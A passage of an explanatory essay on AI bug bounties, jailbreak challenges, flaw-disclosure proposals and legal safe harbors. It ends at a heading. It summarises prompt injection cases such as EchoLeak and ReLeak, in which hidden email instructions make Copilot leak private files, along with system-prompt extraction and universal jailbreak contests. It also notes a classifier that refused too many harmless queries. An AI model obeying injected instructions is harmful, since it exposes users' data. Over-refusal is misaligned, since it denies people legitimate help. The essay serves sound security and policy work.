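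This is an objection to how the companies measure harm. A company could count harm to outsiders when judging reports, but its triage team would have a much harder job. Engineers can usually check whether an assistant sent a file to a stranger. To tell whether a hidden line kept somebody from getting a job, they would need to know who else applied and how the recruiter used the score. Harm to another user's account is a narrow measure, but different people can apply it and get roughly the same answer.

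Defenders also reply that people can report the harms a security program excludes through other channels. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that content reports submitted through Google's products help its safety teams carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training", which is a sensible use for reports about behavior a model has learned.

Some companies also offer bounties for reports on the gravest harms. OpenAI periodically runs private bounty campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In 2024 Anthropic offered rewards for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. A report about weapons can therefore get expert attention even if it involves no stolen data, provided it fits a program open at the time.

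The reply is much weaker for the CV, which has nothing to do with weapons. The recruiter is best placed to press a feedback button but may never learn that anything went wrong. A researcher who discovers the trick could use the button too, but would be reporting a repeatable attack on other people through a channel meant for complaints about content.

Microsoft comes closer to closing this gap, because its Security Response Center accepts most reports about content as well as reports of vulnerabilities. It makes an exception for child sexual abuse material, which people must report through other tools. But its published scheme does not rate the severity of content issues. The scheme lists both profanity and weapons information that is hard to find elsewhere as content categories, and it classes a report about either only as in or out of scope.

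## The case for paying for selected behavior flaws

Getting a chatbot to swear and getting it to explain how to spread a disease both expose behavior flaws, but few people would want a company to pay equally for the two reports. OpenAI and Anthropic leave most behavior flaws out of their bounties and pay for a few that they can define tightly enough for staff to tell whether an outside report qualifies. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty names harmful results that staff can check. For jailbreaks, where the result is only text, both companies set a fixed test and pay people who pass it.

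### Harmful results that staff can check

OpenAI opened the safety bounty on March 25, 2026, with three categories. One covers agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, such as by browsing or sending messages. Besides the hijacking and harmful actions from the email example, it covers prohibited actions by an OpenAI agent on OpenAI's own website at scale. The category includes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to email, databases and other services. According to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, the harms OpenAI has in mind there include unauthorized access to data and actions taken under another person's account.

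In the second category, a reporter can earn a reward for getting a model to output proprietary information related to its reasoning, or for exposing other OpenAI proprietary information. The third category, account and platform integrity, covers ways to evade a ban, bypass controls on automated use, or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide how far to trust an account. If a flaw gives people features or data they have no permission to use, OpenAI wants it reported to its security bounty instead.

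Staff can check most of these claims, such as whether an agent sent a file or a banned user regained access, without judging how bad a piece of writing is. But ease of checking can't be the only reason these flaws were selected. The program pays for some flaws that harm OpenAI more than its users, such as leaked details of a model's reasoning, while leaving out many that users would notice. It also covers ban evasion, which may not involve a model at all.

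OpenAI gives two examples of the general jailbreaks it excludes, one that produces rude language and one that produces information people can easily find with a search engine. The first example rules out the homework helper. Other flaws might qualify case by case if they have a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy, but the second requirement is much harder to meet. The hidden line in the CV could keep a good candidate from getting a job, but nobody knows of a discrete change that stops a model from following instructions in what it reads. A missing age check on one feature would be a better fit for a reward, because engineers could add the check.

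The reporter may also have to propose a fix. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a top reward of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible issue whose report includes clear recommended steps or mitigations. This is hard for outsiders, who can't see OpenAI's training data or filters. They can sensibly recommend that an agent ask its user before sending an email, but they can rarely recommend a specific change to something a model has learned. So the program favors behavior flaws that engineers can fix in the software around the model, which are the most like ordinary bugs.

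### Turning jailbreaks into a test

OpenAI's biology bounty pays for the kind of flaw that its safety bounty excludes. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April 23 to June 22, challenged people to find one prompt that would get the model to answer five biology safety questions. They had to use GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. The first person to succeed on all five questions would get $25,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial successes.

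These rules address most of the problems that Brown and Jaycox raised at Google. They thought a jailbreak's impact was hard to assess, but OpenAI picked the questions, so it could decide what a dangerous answer looks like before any report arrived. Duplicates matter less when only the first full winner gets the main prize. The clean chat and single product also make claims easier to check, since staff don't have to reconstruct a long conversation or work out which filters were running.

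The rules limit how much OpenAI pays for jailbreaks, though they don't reduce the endless supply. OpenAI would owe one main prize for that round whether GPT-5.5 had one universal jailbreak or a thousand. It would learn that somebody could get past all its safeguards at once, and it would have a working example to study. Those benefits are worth paying for even if fixing the example leaves other jailbreaks in place.

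Anthropic had used this design since 2024. In August of that year, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against safeguards it had not yet released. The company would count a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions", so staff had a number to check.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a round of testing in which 183 people tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. The model was protected by prototype classifiers, which are filters that Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months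 and could use any technique, but only detailed answers to all ten questions counted. None found a single jailbreak that produced all ten.

Another round followed in 2025, when Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack an updated version before its release. Quinn puts the top reward that year at $25,000. Anthropic now runs an ongoing program with a top reward of $35,000. Unlike in the earlier rounds, participants attack safeguards that are already in use, Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of its latest setup, and the questions are all about biological threats. Anthropic also pays on a sliding scale instead of pass or fail, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

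Anthropic also pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, while OpenAI's April rules gave the main prize only to the first. Anthropic's approach is more generous, but it brings back the problem of duplicates, because somebody has to decide whether a second jailbreak is new or a rewording of an earlier one. Anthropic's public description doesn't define "novel" and leaves it to the company to decide what qualifies.

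OpenAI has since made its program ongoing as well. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would accept applications continuously, starting with GPT-5.6 and moving to later models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. The target therefore stays fixed during each test but changes with every new model. If nobody wins one year and three people win the next, the safeguards may have become weaker, or the model may have become more capable and so better able to give a full answer.

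### Admission and secrecy

Members of the public need approval to take part. OpenAI invites people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" (people authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and reviews applications from others, who give their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic also reviews applications and then invites people through HackerOne. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement. Restricted entry is not unique to jailbreak bounties. Microsoft has also limited some of its bounties, including one for Microsoft 365 Copilot that ran for about a month in early 2026 and was open only to participants in a live hacking event.

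Companies have good reason to be careful with these bounties, because anyone who wins one has obtained answers that the company considers dangerous and has a prompt that would get those answers for other people. Even the list of questions could help someone plan an attack, since it shows what specialists think is worth asking.

But the agreements cover much more than dangerous material. Participants in Anthropic's program may say publicly that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to reveal jailbreaks, test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models they tested or the names of other participants. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications, so a participant who thinks OpenAI wrongly refused a reward apparently could not publish the refusal email.

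Anthropic, meanwhile, may use, store, share and publish participants' submissions indefinitely, so it can choose which results the public sees. Confidentiality can also hinder repairs at other companies. The two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's vulnerability note worked against several companies' services, but a participant who found a similar one through Anthropic's program would need Anthropic's consent to warn the others. A narrower agreement could keep the questions and prompts secret while letting participants say whether they had succeeded, on which model, and whether the company had fixed the flaw.

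A person who finds a universal jailbreak by accident would have to apply, be accepted and sign the agreement before they could be paid. Anthropic says one aim of its program is to give people a central, legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, but the reward is for new ones.

### What the companies pay

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and that people can earn bonuses for good reports and for loyalty to the program. Google pays bonuses for quality and novelty, and heise online's *Google* lists Search, the Gemini app, Gmail and Drive among the flagship products with the highest rewards. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* bases rewards on the type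 of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report.

| Program | Highest published reward | What it is for | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product; $100,000 for an exceptional one; $172,000 with bonuses | Security vulnerabilities | November 2026 |
| OpenAI safety | $7,500 | Severe, consistently reproducible safety or abuse flaws, with recommended fixes | March 2026 |
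| OpenAI biology | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that passes the biology test | July 2026 |
| Google AI | $20,000; $30,000 with bonuses | Serious flaws in flagship AI products | October 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot | $30,000 for code injection; $8,000 for inference manipulation | Critical flaws with high-quality reports | April 2026 |
| Anthropic model safety | $35,000 | A new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed biological information | No date given |

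OpenAI offers almost seven times as much for a biology jailbreak as for the worst flaw in its safety bounty, and more than the normal maximum for a critical security flaw. Anthropic's reward for a universal jailbreak has more than doubled since 2024. Both companies exclude jailbreaks from their general bounties, so these amounts suggest that they strongly want reports of a small number of them. OpenAI's safety bounty pays less than its security bounty, which suggests that it still values conventional vulnerabilities more than most behavior flaws, though the safety figure is eight months older.

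Microsoft offers different maximum awards for flaws it rates equally severe. It rates a prompt injection Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data without the victim clicking anything, and pays up to $8,000 for it as inference manipulation. Critical code injection, in which the attacker gets a system to run the attacker's own code, earns up to $30,000. Microsoft evidently judges severity by harm but sets the award partly by cause. An older version of its awards page, last revised in November 2024, offered up to $30,000 for inference manipulation too. The current page's revision history lists changes to the awards but no reason for the cut.

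The practical difference may be smaller than it looks. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, so it might treat a prompt injection that leaks data as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000. In April 2025, Microsoft also announced that it would keep a 100% bonus on all Copilot awards (Microsoft, 2025). If that bonus still applies, every figure in the Copilot row doubles.

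Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what people earn. A few days after the safety bounty opened, Quinn reported that it had paid two rewards, averaging $500. OpenAI's security bounty, which had a maximum of $100,000 at the time, had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. Two payments are too few for a firm comparison, but the typical security reward was far below the maximum.

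The size of a reward also reflects how hard the work is. Someone who enters a jailbreak bounty may spend weeks and get nothing, as happened to everyone in Anthropic's ten-question round, so the company has to offer a large prize to attract skilled people. A high reward for jailbreaks therefore doesn't prove that a company considers them worse than data theft.

The maximum rewards also don't show how much a company spends. OpenAI's April round could pay the full prize to only one winner, while a security bounty can pay for any number of flaws. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* gives a much larger total for Microsoft, but that total covers all the company's products, so it doesn't show how much Microsoft paid for Copilot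 flaws.

### What the test measures

The fixed test makes a jailbreak easy to judge, but its five or ten questions are a small sample of what people might ask, so the result is limited evidence of whether a company's safeguards work. Anthropic's rounds show how much the result can depend on the rules.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that HackerOne calls borderline universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

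Only the first team clearly succeeded under a rule that a single jailbreak must pass every level. But all four teams got the model through every level, and someone who wanted the forbidden answers would hardly care how many prompts it took. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the company focuses on universal jailbreaks because they pose the greatest risk of enabling real-world harm. That is plausible, because a person trying to make a weapon would have many follow-up questions and could reuse the same jailbreak for each. But the strict test then measures how easily an attacker can get answers, and a model can pass it even if a patient attacker can still get every answer.

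The ten-question round has the opposite weakness, because a filter can pass it by refusing too much. Nobody beat the prototype, but JikGuard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system* quotes an admission that it "refused too many harmless queries". A filter that blocked every question about biology would pass any test of this kind but be useless to students. A bounty doesn't measure how often the safeguards refuse legitimate requests, which one also needs to know to interpret a round with no winners.

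A short list of questions can also miss a serious jailbreak. If a jailbreak works on 80% of all dangerous biology questions, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that it gets all five answers on one try is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For ten questions, the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In practice the odds are probably better, because similar questions tend to succeed or fail together and participants can keep revising a prompt. Partial awards and Anthropic's sliding scale also give people a reason to report a jailbreak that falls short.

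A company can also make the reverse error, paying for a universal jailbreak but receiving something much narrower. Anthropic shares its questions with participants, who can adjust a prompt until it works on those questions, and it may then fail on others. Researchers who test machine-learning systems usually guard against this by holding back some questions. Companies could do the same by testing each winning prompt on questions the participant has never seen. Their public rules don't mention this step, although their staff may take it anyway.

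Anthropic also measured how often jailbreaks succeed, without requiring one prompt to get every answer. The first version of its classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This gives a better idea of how much the filters help in general, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack that still works. Bounty participants look for those attacks, so the two measurements are more useful together.

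Neither helps much with subjects the company didn't choose. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was potentially narrow, and the argument Willison quoted concerned requests about defending software. A narrow jailbreak about software would fail both companies' biology tests, however good their questions are. Anthropic's 2024 bounty did cover cybersecurity, and it still runs occasional programs on particular safeguards, so it could write a test for that subject. It would first have to decide which answers about software are dangerous, even though defenders need many of the same answers.

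## The case for one reporting system for every kind of flaw

Lawyers have filed court briefs that cite cases a language model invented. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, though nobody had attacked a system. Reporting this flaw would earn nothing from the biology bounties, and both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude hallucinations from their security programs. Some researchers think companies should accept reports of every kind of flaw, judge them under common rules, and tell anyone else whose product has the same flaw.

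*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes extending coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the procedure curl followed for its token leak, to any "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope". It also proposes a public list of these flaws, modeled on the CVE list.

### Holding a model to its own documentation

Under this proposal, a company has to publish what its model is for, how well it should perform and which problems the company doesn't plan to fix. This information goes in an extended model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limits. Someone reporting a flaw then has to show that the model's behavior contradicts what the company published.

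Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose card lists a maximum miss rate of 10% for malicious programs. One missed virus is not a flaw, because the maker already expects some misses, but good evidence that the detector misses 25% would show one. Similarly, they say that a report of one spam email getting through a filter is of little use, but a report of an easy way past the filter may require the maker to change how the filter works.

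The proposed report form includes details of the reporter and the system, a description of the flaw as either a single error or a systematic one, an explanation of how it contradicts the model card, and sample inputs with the outputs they produced. The company checks that the samples support the claim and then decides whether the behavior violates the card. It can also reject a report because the samples are unrepresentative.

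A reporter who disagrees could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential company data. This would be a big change from the CVE rules, under which a product's maker often gets the first decision. Cattell and colleagues also want software to retest accepted flaws periodically, since a fix in one version of a model may not carry over to the next.

The obvious weakness is that a company can avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the model card for one of Mistral's models was too sparse for their process, because Mistral meant other developers to build on the model. They propose a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, flaws in that use become reportable, even if the company never mentioned that use. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

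### What companies accept now

The AI industry is far from having such a system, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a later version of their study of 264 AI companies. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish contact details for security reports.

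Ninety-six companies (36%) had no reporting channel, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a confidential model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
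| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts are small, so the share would rise from 27% to 36% if one more company accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them. The study's summary gives 17% for hallucinations, but one in seven is 14%.

A company may accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see the rules of private bounty programs or what companies fix after their own testing.

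Lists of accepted flaws can also go out of date. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. A system open to every kind of flaw would not have needed an update to accept them.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Of its 1,130 incidents through the end of 2024, they linked 320 to companies whose policies they had studied. About 26% involved discrimination or toxic content and 15% involved misinformation, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content.

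That gap is striking, but the database depends heavily on press coverage and public submissions. Misinformation is designed to attract attention, and journalists have good reason to cover it when it concerns politics. A company can fix a security flaw quietly, and attacks that nobody detects don't make the news. So the figures can't show how common each kind of failure is, though they do show that harmful and false content causes many of the failures the public hears about.

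Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter. In their view, AI has mainly changed how much harm people expect a product to prevent. They recommend that companies at least track model-behavior flaws through dedicated reporting channels and let outside researchers study the data. They don't argue that security programs should accept reports of these flaws, or show that companies should pay for such reports.

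### A trial at a hacking conference

Cattell and others tried out the proposal in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. The organizers deliberately made claims in the model card that no model could meet. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

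Reviewing the reports was hard work, and McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. They checked the simplest things first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic flaw.

To keep people interested, the reviewers introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller reward, and by the end of the first day the reviewers had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. In less than two days, they had run into the problem of endless jailbreaks that Brown and Jaycox described at Google.

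The small payments did help, though. One security engineer began by submitting single jailbreaks, was frustrated when the reviewers rejected them, and later showed that people could systematically get past WildGuard. McGregor and colleagues say the engineer, who earned $2,350 in total, would have given up without the early $50 rewards.

This makes their proposed answer to the workload less convincing. They recommend a reputation system like Bugcrowd's, which filters reports by the reporter's past success. It would save reviewers a lot of time, but it might also have filtered out the security engineer on the first day. This participant benefited from repeated conversations with the reviewers, who were in effect running a help desk. A company with millions of users can't offer that to everyone who writes in.

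The reviewers also struggled to decide what counted as harmful. The same answer could be fine for one user and dangerous for another, and laws and norms differed between countries. They needed legal experts for some reports, and for others they had to find out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company unable to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse. That would make triage easier, but a company without doctors on its review team would have a model that refused medical questions.

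One result supports handling behavior reports and technical reports together. While processing reports, many of them about jailbreaks, the reviewers discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than they expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a guaranteed refusal. This was a specific, fixable mistake in the software around the model, and the reviewers found it through reports that most security programs would have excluded.

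A less encouraging result came from a policy researcher, who showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, although other documents from the institute ruled out that use. The reviewers responded by adding a warning to the model card. McGregor and colleagues think this substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the harm done by invented court cases. That may be true, but only for users who read model cards, and the model's answers stayed the same. If a flaw is defined as a mismatch between a model's behavior and its documentation, a company can resolve it by changing the documentation and leaving the model as it is.

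The trial was a weaker test of the appeals panel. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but people from OLMo's own safety program decided which reports succeeded. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions.

### One form for many companies

Another obstacle is that researchers often don't know where to send a report. Longpre, a co-author of the DEF CON study, worked on this problem with Zhu and colleagues in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organizations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

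The systems had little in common. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit that helps run the CVE program, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used it through a website, a direct connection or another company's product, but most forms collected only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public, which affects its urgency, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included that question.

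Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI, which accepts any flaw. Their definition of a flaw is broader than the one used at DEF CON because it includes violations of implicit policies as well as written ones. A company therefore can't avoid reports by publishing a short model card, but somebody has to decide what the implicit policy is.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Someone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities and can't continue, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Everyone else's answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can fill up to 30. The reporter can download the result or send it to any of dozens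 of companies, security agencies and databases, in a format their software can read.

This is also the main reply to people who worry that a wider system would bury urgent security reports under complaints about wrong answers. Reports submitted through one form can still go into separate queues. The invented court case has caused harm without an attacker, while the hidden line in a CV needs one, so the answers to the opening questions would already separate them.

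The form's earlier questions would not separate an assistant that leaks private email from a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make nerve gas, because someone with bad intent could use either. A later question about the type of flaw should separate them, but the reporter may answer it wrong. The company would still need people who can recognize a data leak in a badly completed form. The form should help those people by giving them more information, but they would still have to make the decision.

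Making reports easier to send also makes it easier to send poor ones. A person who misunderstands how a model works could send a mistaken report to a dozen companies at once, and curl's experience suggests that people send worthless reports in large numbers. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their form increases reporting or speeds up triage. Watching security researchers use early versions to report real flaws helped them improve the wording, but it can't show what will happen when the general public starts using the form.

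### The danger of sharing a working attack

A recipient needs enough detail to reproduce a flaw, and for a jailbreak that usually means the prompt. If a reporter sends that prompt to twenty organizations, an attacker has to compromise only one of them to get it. McGregor and colleagues accept that disclosure can give attackers a guide to flaws before anyone has fixed them, and they consider when to disclose an open question.

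Longpre and colleagues reply that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally and that the reporter chooses who receives them. This gives attackers one less tempting target, but each recipient still has a copy. It would be safer to send most organizations a warning that describes the effect and give the prompt only to companies whose models it works on. The form allows something close to this, but it relies on the reporter to choose the right recipients.

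If reports stay private, a company that learns of a flaw may not tell other companies whose models share it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Ordinary disclosure deadlines are a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication, and researchers have already used one for a model flaw. Cattell and colleagues describe a team that found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and waited 90 days before publishing.

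### Legal protection

Researchers can get into trouble for testing a model before they have found anything to report. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre described people who fear losing their accounts, or their chance of a job at an AI company, if they test a model without permission. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. They want policymakers to prioritize a safe harbor for good-faith research.

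Existing promises to protect researchers mostly concern security. IBM (2025) protects people who access a computer solely to test or investigate "a security flaw or vulnerability". GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to sue people or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, and gives them a limited exemption from its site rules. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women would find it hard to rely on either promise.

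Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy still doesn't make clear whether its safe harbor covers people who report jailbreaks. It also doesn't rule out closing a researcher's account, which Longpre says is one of people's worries.

Anthropic's policy is awkward for anyone who wants to notify several companies at once. Anthropic says it will never try to restrict researchers who report similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services, but it asks them not to reveal a vulnerability in its own systems to any third party until it gives written permission. A researcher who used FLARE-AI to send one report to Anthropic, a competitor and CERT/CC might therefore break the rules on which Anthropic's legal promise depends. GitHub, by contrast, gets a commitment from any other affected company not to take legal action against the reporter before it shares details of the report with that company.

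In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies can adopt to authorize testing of their AI systems. According to CyberScoop, it is meant for people who study AI safety and unintended behavior as well as security. It builds partly on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law.

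HackerOne's promise to protect people who do AI research is separate from its older one for security research. Researchers can't always predict which kind of flaw a test will uncover, so if a company adopts only one promise, someone whose chatbot experiment turns up a data leak may be unprotected. Adopting both would fix this, and nobody would have to decide in advance what counts as a vulnerability.

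### What the law requires companies to report

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some flaws and incidents in products with digital elements, such as laptops, operating systems and mobile apps. According to the European Commission's summary of the law, *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available.

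Manufacturers report once, through a single platform, and national security teams share the reports with their counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. In that respect the system resembles what Longpre and colleagues want, but it carries reports from companies to governments and covers only security.

Under the Act, companies have to report a vulnerability only if reliable evidence shows that an attacker has already used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to this. They must also report incidents that affect, or could affect, a product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. If criminals used a hidden instruction in an email to make an assistant leak private files, its maker would probably have to report it. The maker wouldn't have to report a chatbot for inventing a court case, however much harm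 the invention caused.

It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. Its general definition of a vulnerability covers any flaw that a "cyber threat" can exploit, which might include some jailbreaks. But the duty to report may not apply when a user jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account, because the user has not clearly exploited a flaw "in a system without permission of the system owner".

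Other European rules cover failures beyond security. Longpre and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, which requires incident reporting for high-risk AI systems. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements remain separate. A company could therefore have to report one failure under both laws, and FLARE-AI's form doesn't prepare these reports for regulators.

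The Cyber Resilience Act puts some pressure on companies that use other people's software. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide from the country's cybersecurity center, a manufacturer must report an exploited vulnerability in a third-party component once it confirms that its own product is affected. This duty would apply to the maker of an email assistant even if another company had supplied the vulnerable part. But it doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher reports privately and no criminal has used, so the company's own policy still largely determines what happens to that report.

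## Prompt injection reports that companies and researchers classed differently

Most policies are ambiguous about prompt injection reports, so companies' decisions on real reports are better evidence of what they count as a security vulnerability. In several public cases from 2025 and 2026, the company and the researcher agreed on what had happened but not on whether it was a vulnerability.

### EchoLeak

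In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs, by sending its user an email. The user didn't have to open the email or click anything. Copilot would follow the email's hidden instructions, look through private emails, spreadsheets and chats, and leak what it found.

Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. According to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered related security issues in May. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, dates the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On June 11, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 and Aim published its research, which it had held until the flaw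 was fixed. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists the flaw as critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

Nobody disputed that this was a vulnerability. An outsider could extract another person's private data from a product whose permissions should have prevented it, without the victim doing anything unusual. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss said the fix still took five months, which he called "on the (very) high side". He told Goldman that Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and explain the flaw to them.

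EchoLeak also helps clarify whether asking an assistant for something counts as user interaction, which Microsoft's severity table leaves open. In a text republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, the security company Varonis contrasts EchoLeak with one of its own Copilot findings, partly because its own needed no prompt from the user. EchoLeak apparently did need one, and Microsoft still rated it critical, so an ordinary request to Copilot probably doesn't lower the rating.

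A flaw that requires a click can still get a high severity rating. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker steal emails, login codes and company files from Copilot after one click. Under Microsoft's severity table, a prompt injection like that is Important, but The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical. Its CVSS score was only 6.5 because of the click. SearchLeak combined prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws, which may be why Microsoft rated it above Important.

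Similar flaws appeared despite the agreement about EchoLeak. On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that the malicious email took effect when the user made a legitimate request to Copilot. Microsoft patched the leaks on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and Cato knew of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since they exposed a similar flaw.

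### John Russell's Copilot reports

In early January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. According to the business technology blog TecnetOne, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose Copilot's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer. He had also uploaded a type of file that Copilot was supposed to reject, and run commands in the isolated environment where Copilot executes code. The blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft's conclusion that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities."

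Microsoft said that Russell had not crossed a defined security boundary, that the effects stayed within the user's own session, and that nobody had gained extra privileges or unauthorized access to data. Its Copilot bounty rules similarly list prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker among the reports that typically earn nothing, along with attempts to leak the system prompt.

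Russell replied that Claude had rejected the same inputs, which he said meant that the fault lay in Microsoft's checks and was not an unavoidable limit of language models. This is good evidence that Microsoft could have blocked the inputs, but it doesn't address Microsoft's stated reasons, which concerned what an attacker could gain. A missing check that exposes nobody may still be a bug, like those in the reports that curl's team moves to its public tracker.

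The upload limit is the hardest of these findings to judge. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, considers an exposed system prompt a security problem only if the prompt contains sensitive data or developers rely on it to enforce security. The same test could apply to the upload limit. If Microsoft rejects certain files because Copilot handles them badly, getting one through harms nobody. If it rejects them to protect its servers or enforce an employer's rules, Russell defeated a security control. Microsoft's public reasons don't show which is true.

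### Sandboxes that did not hold

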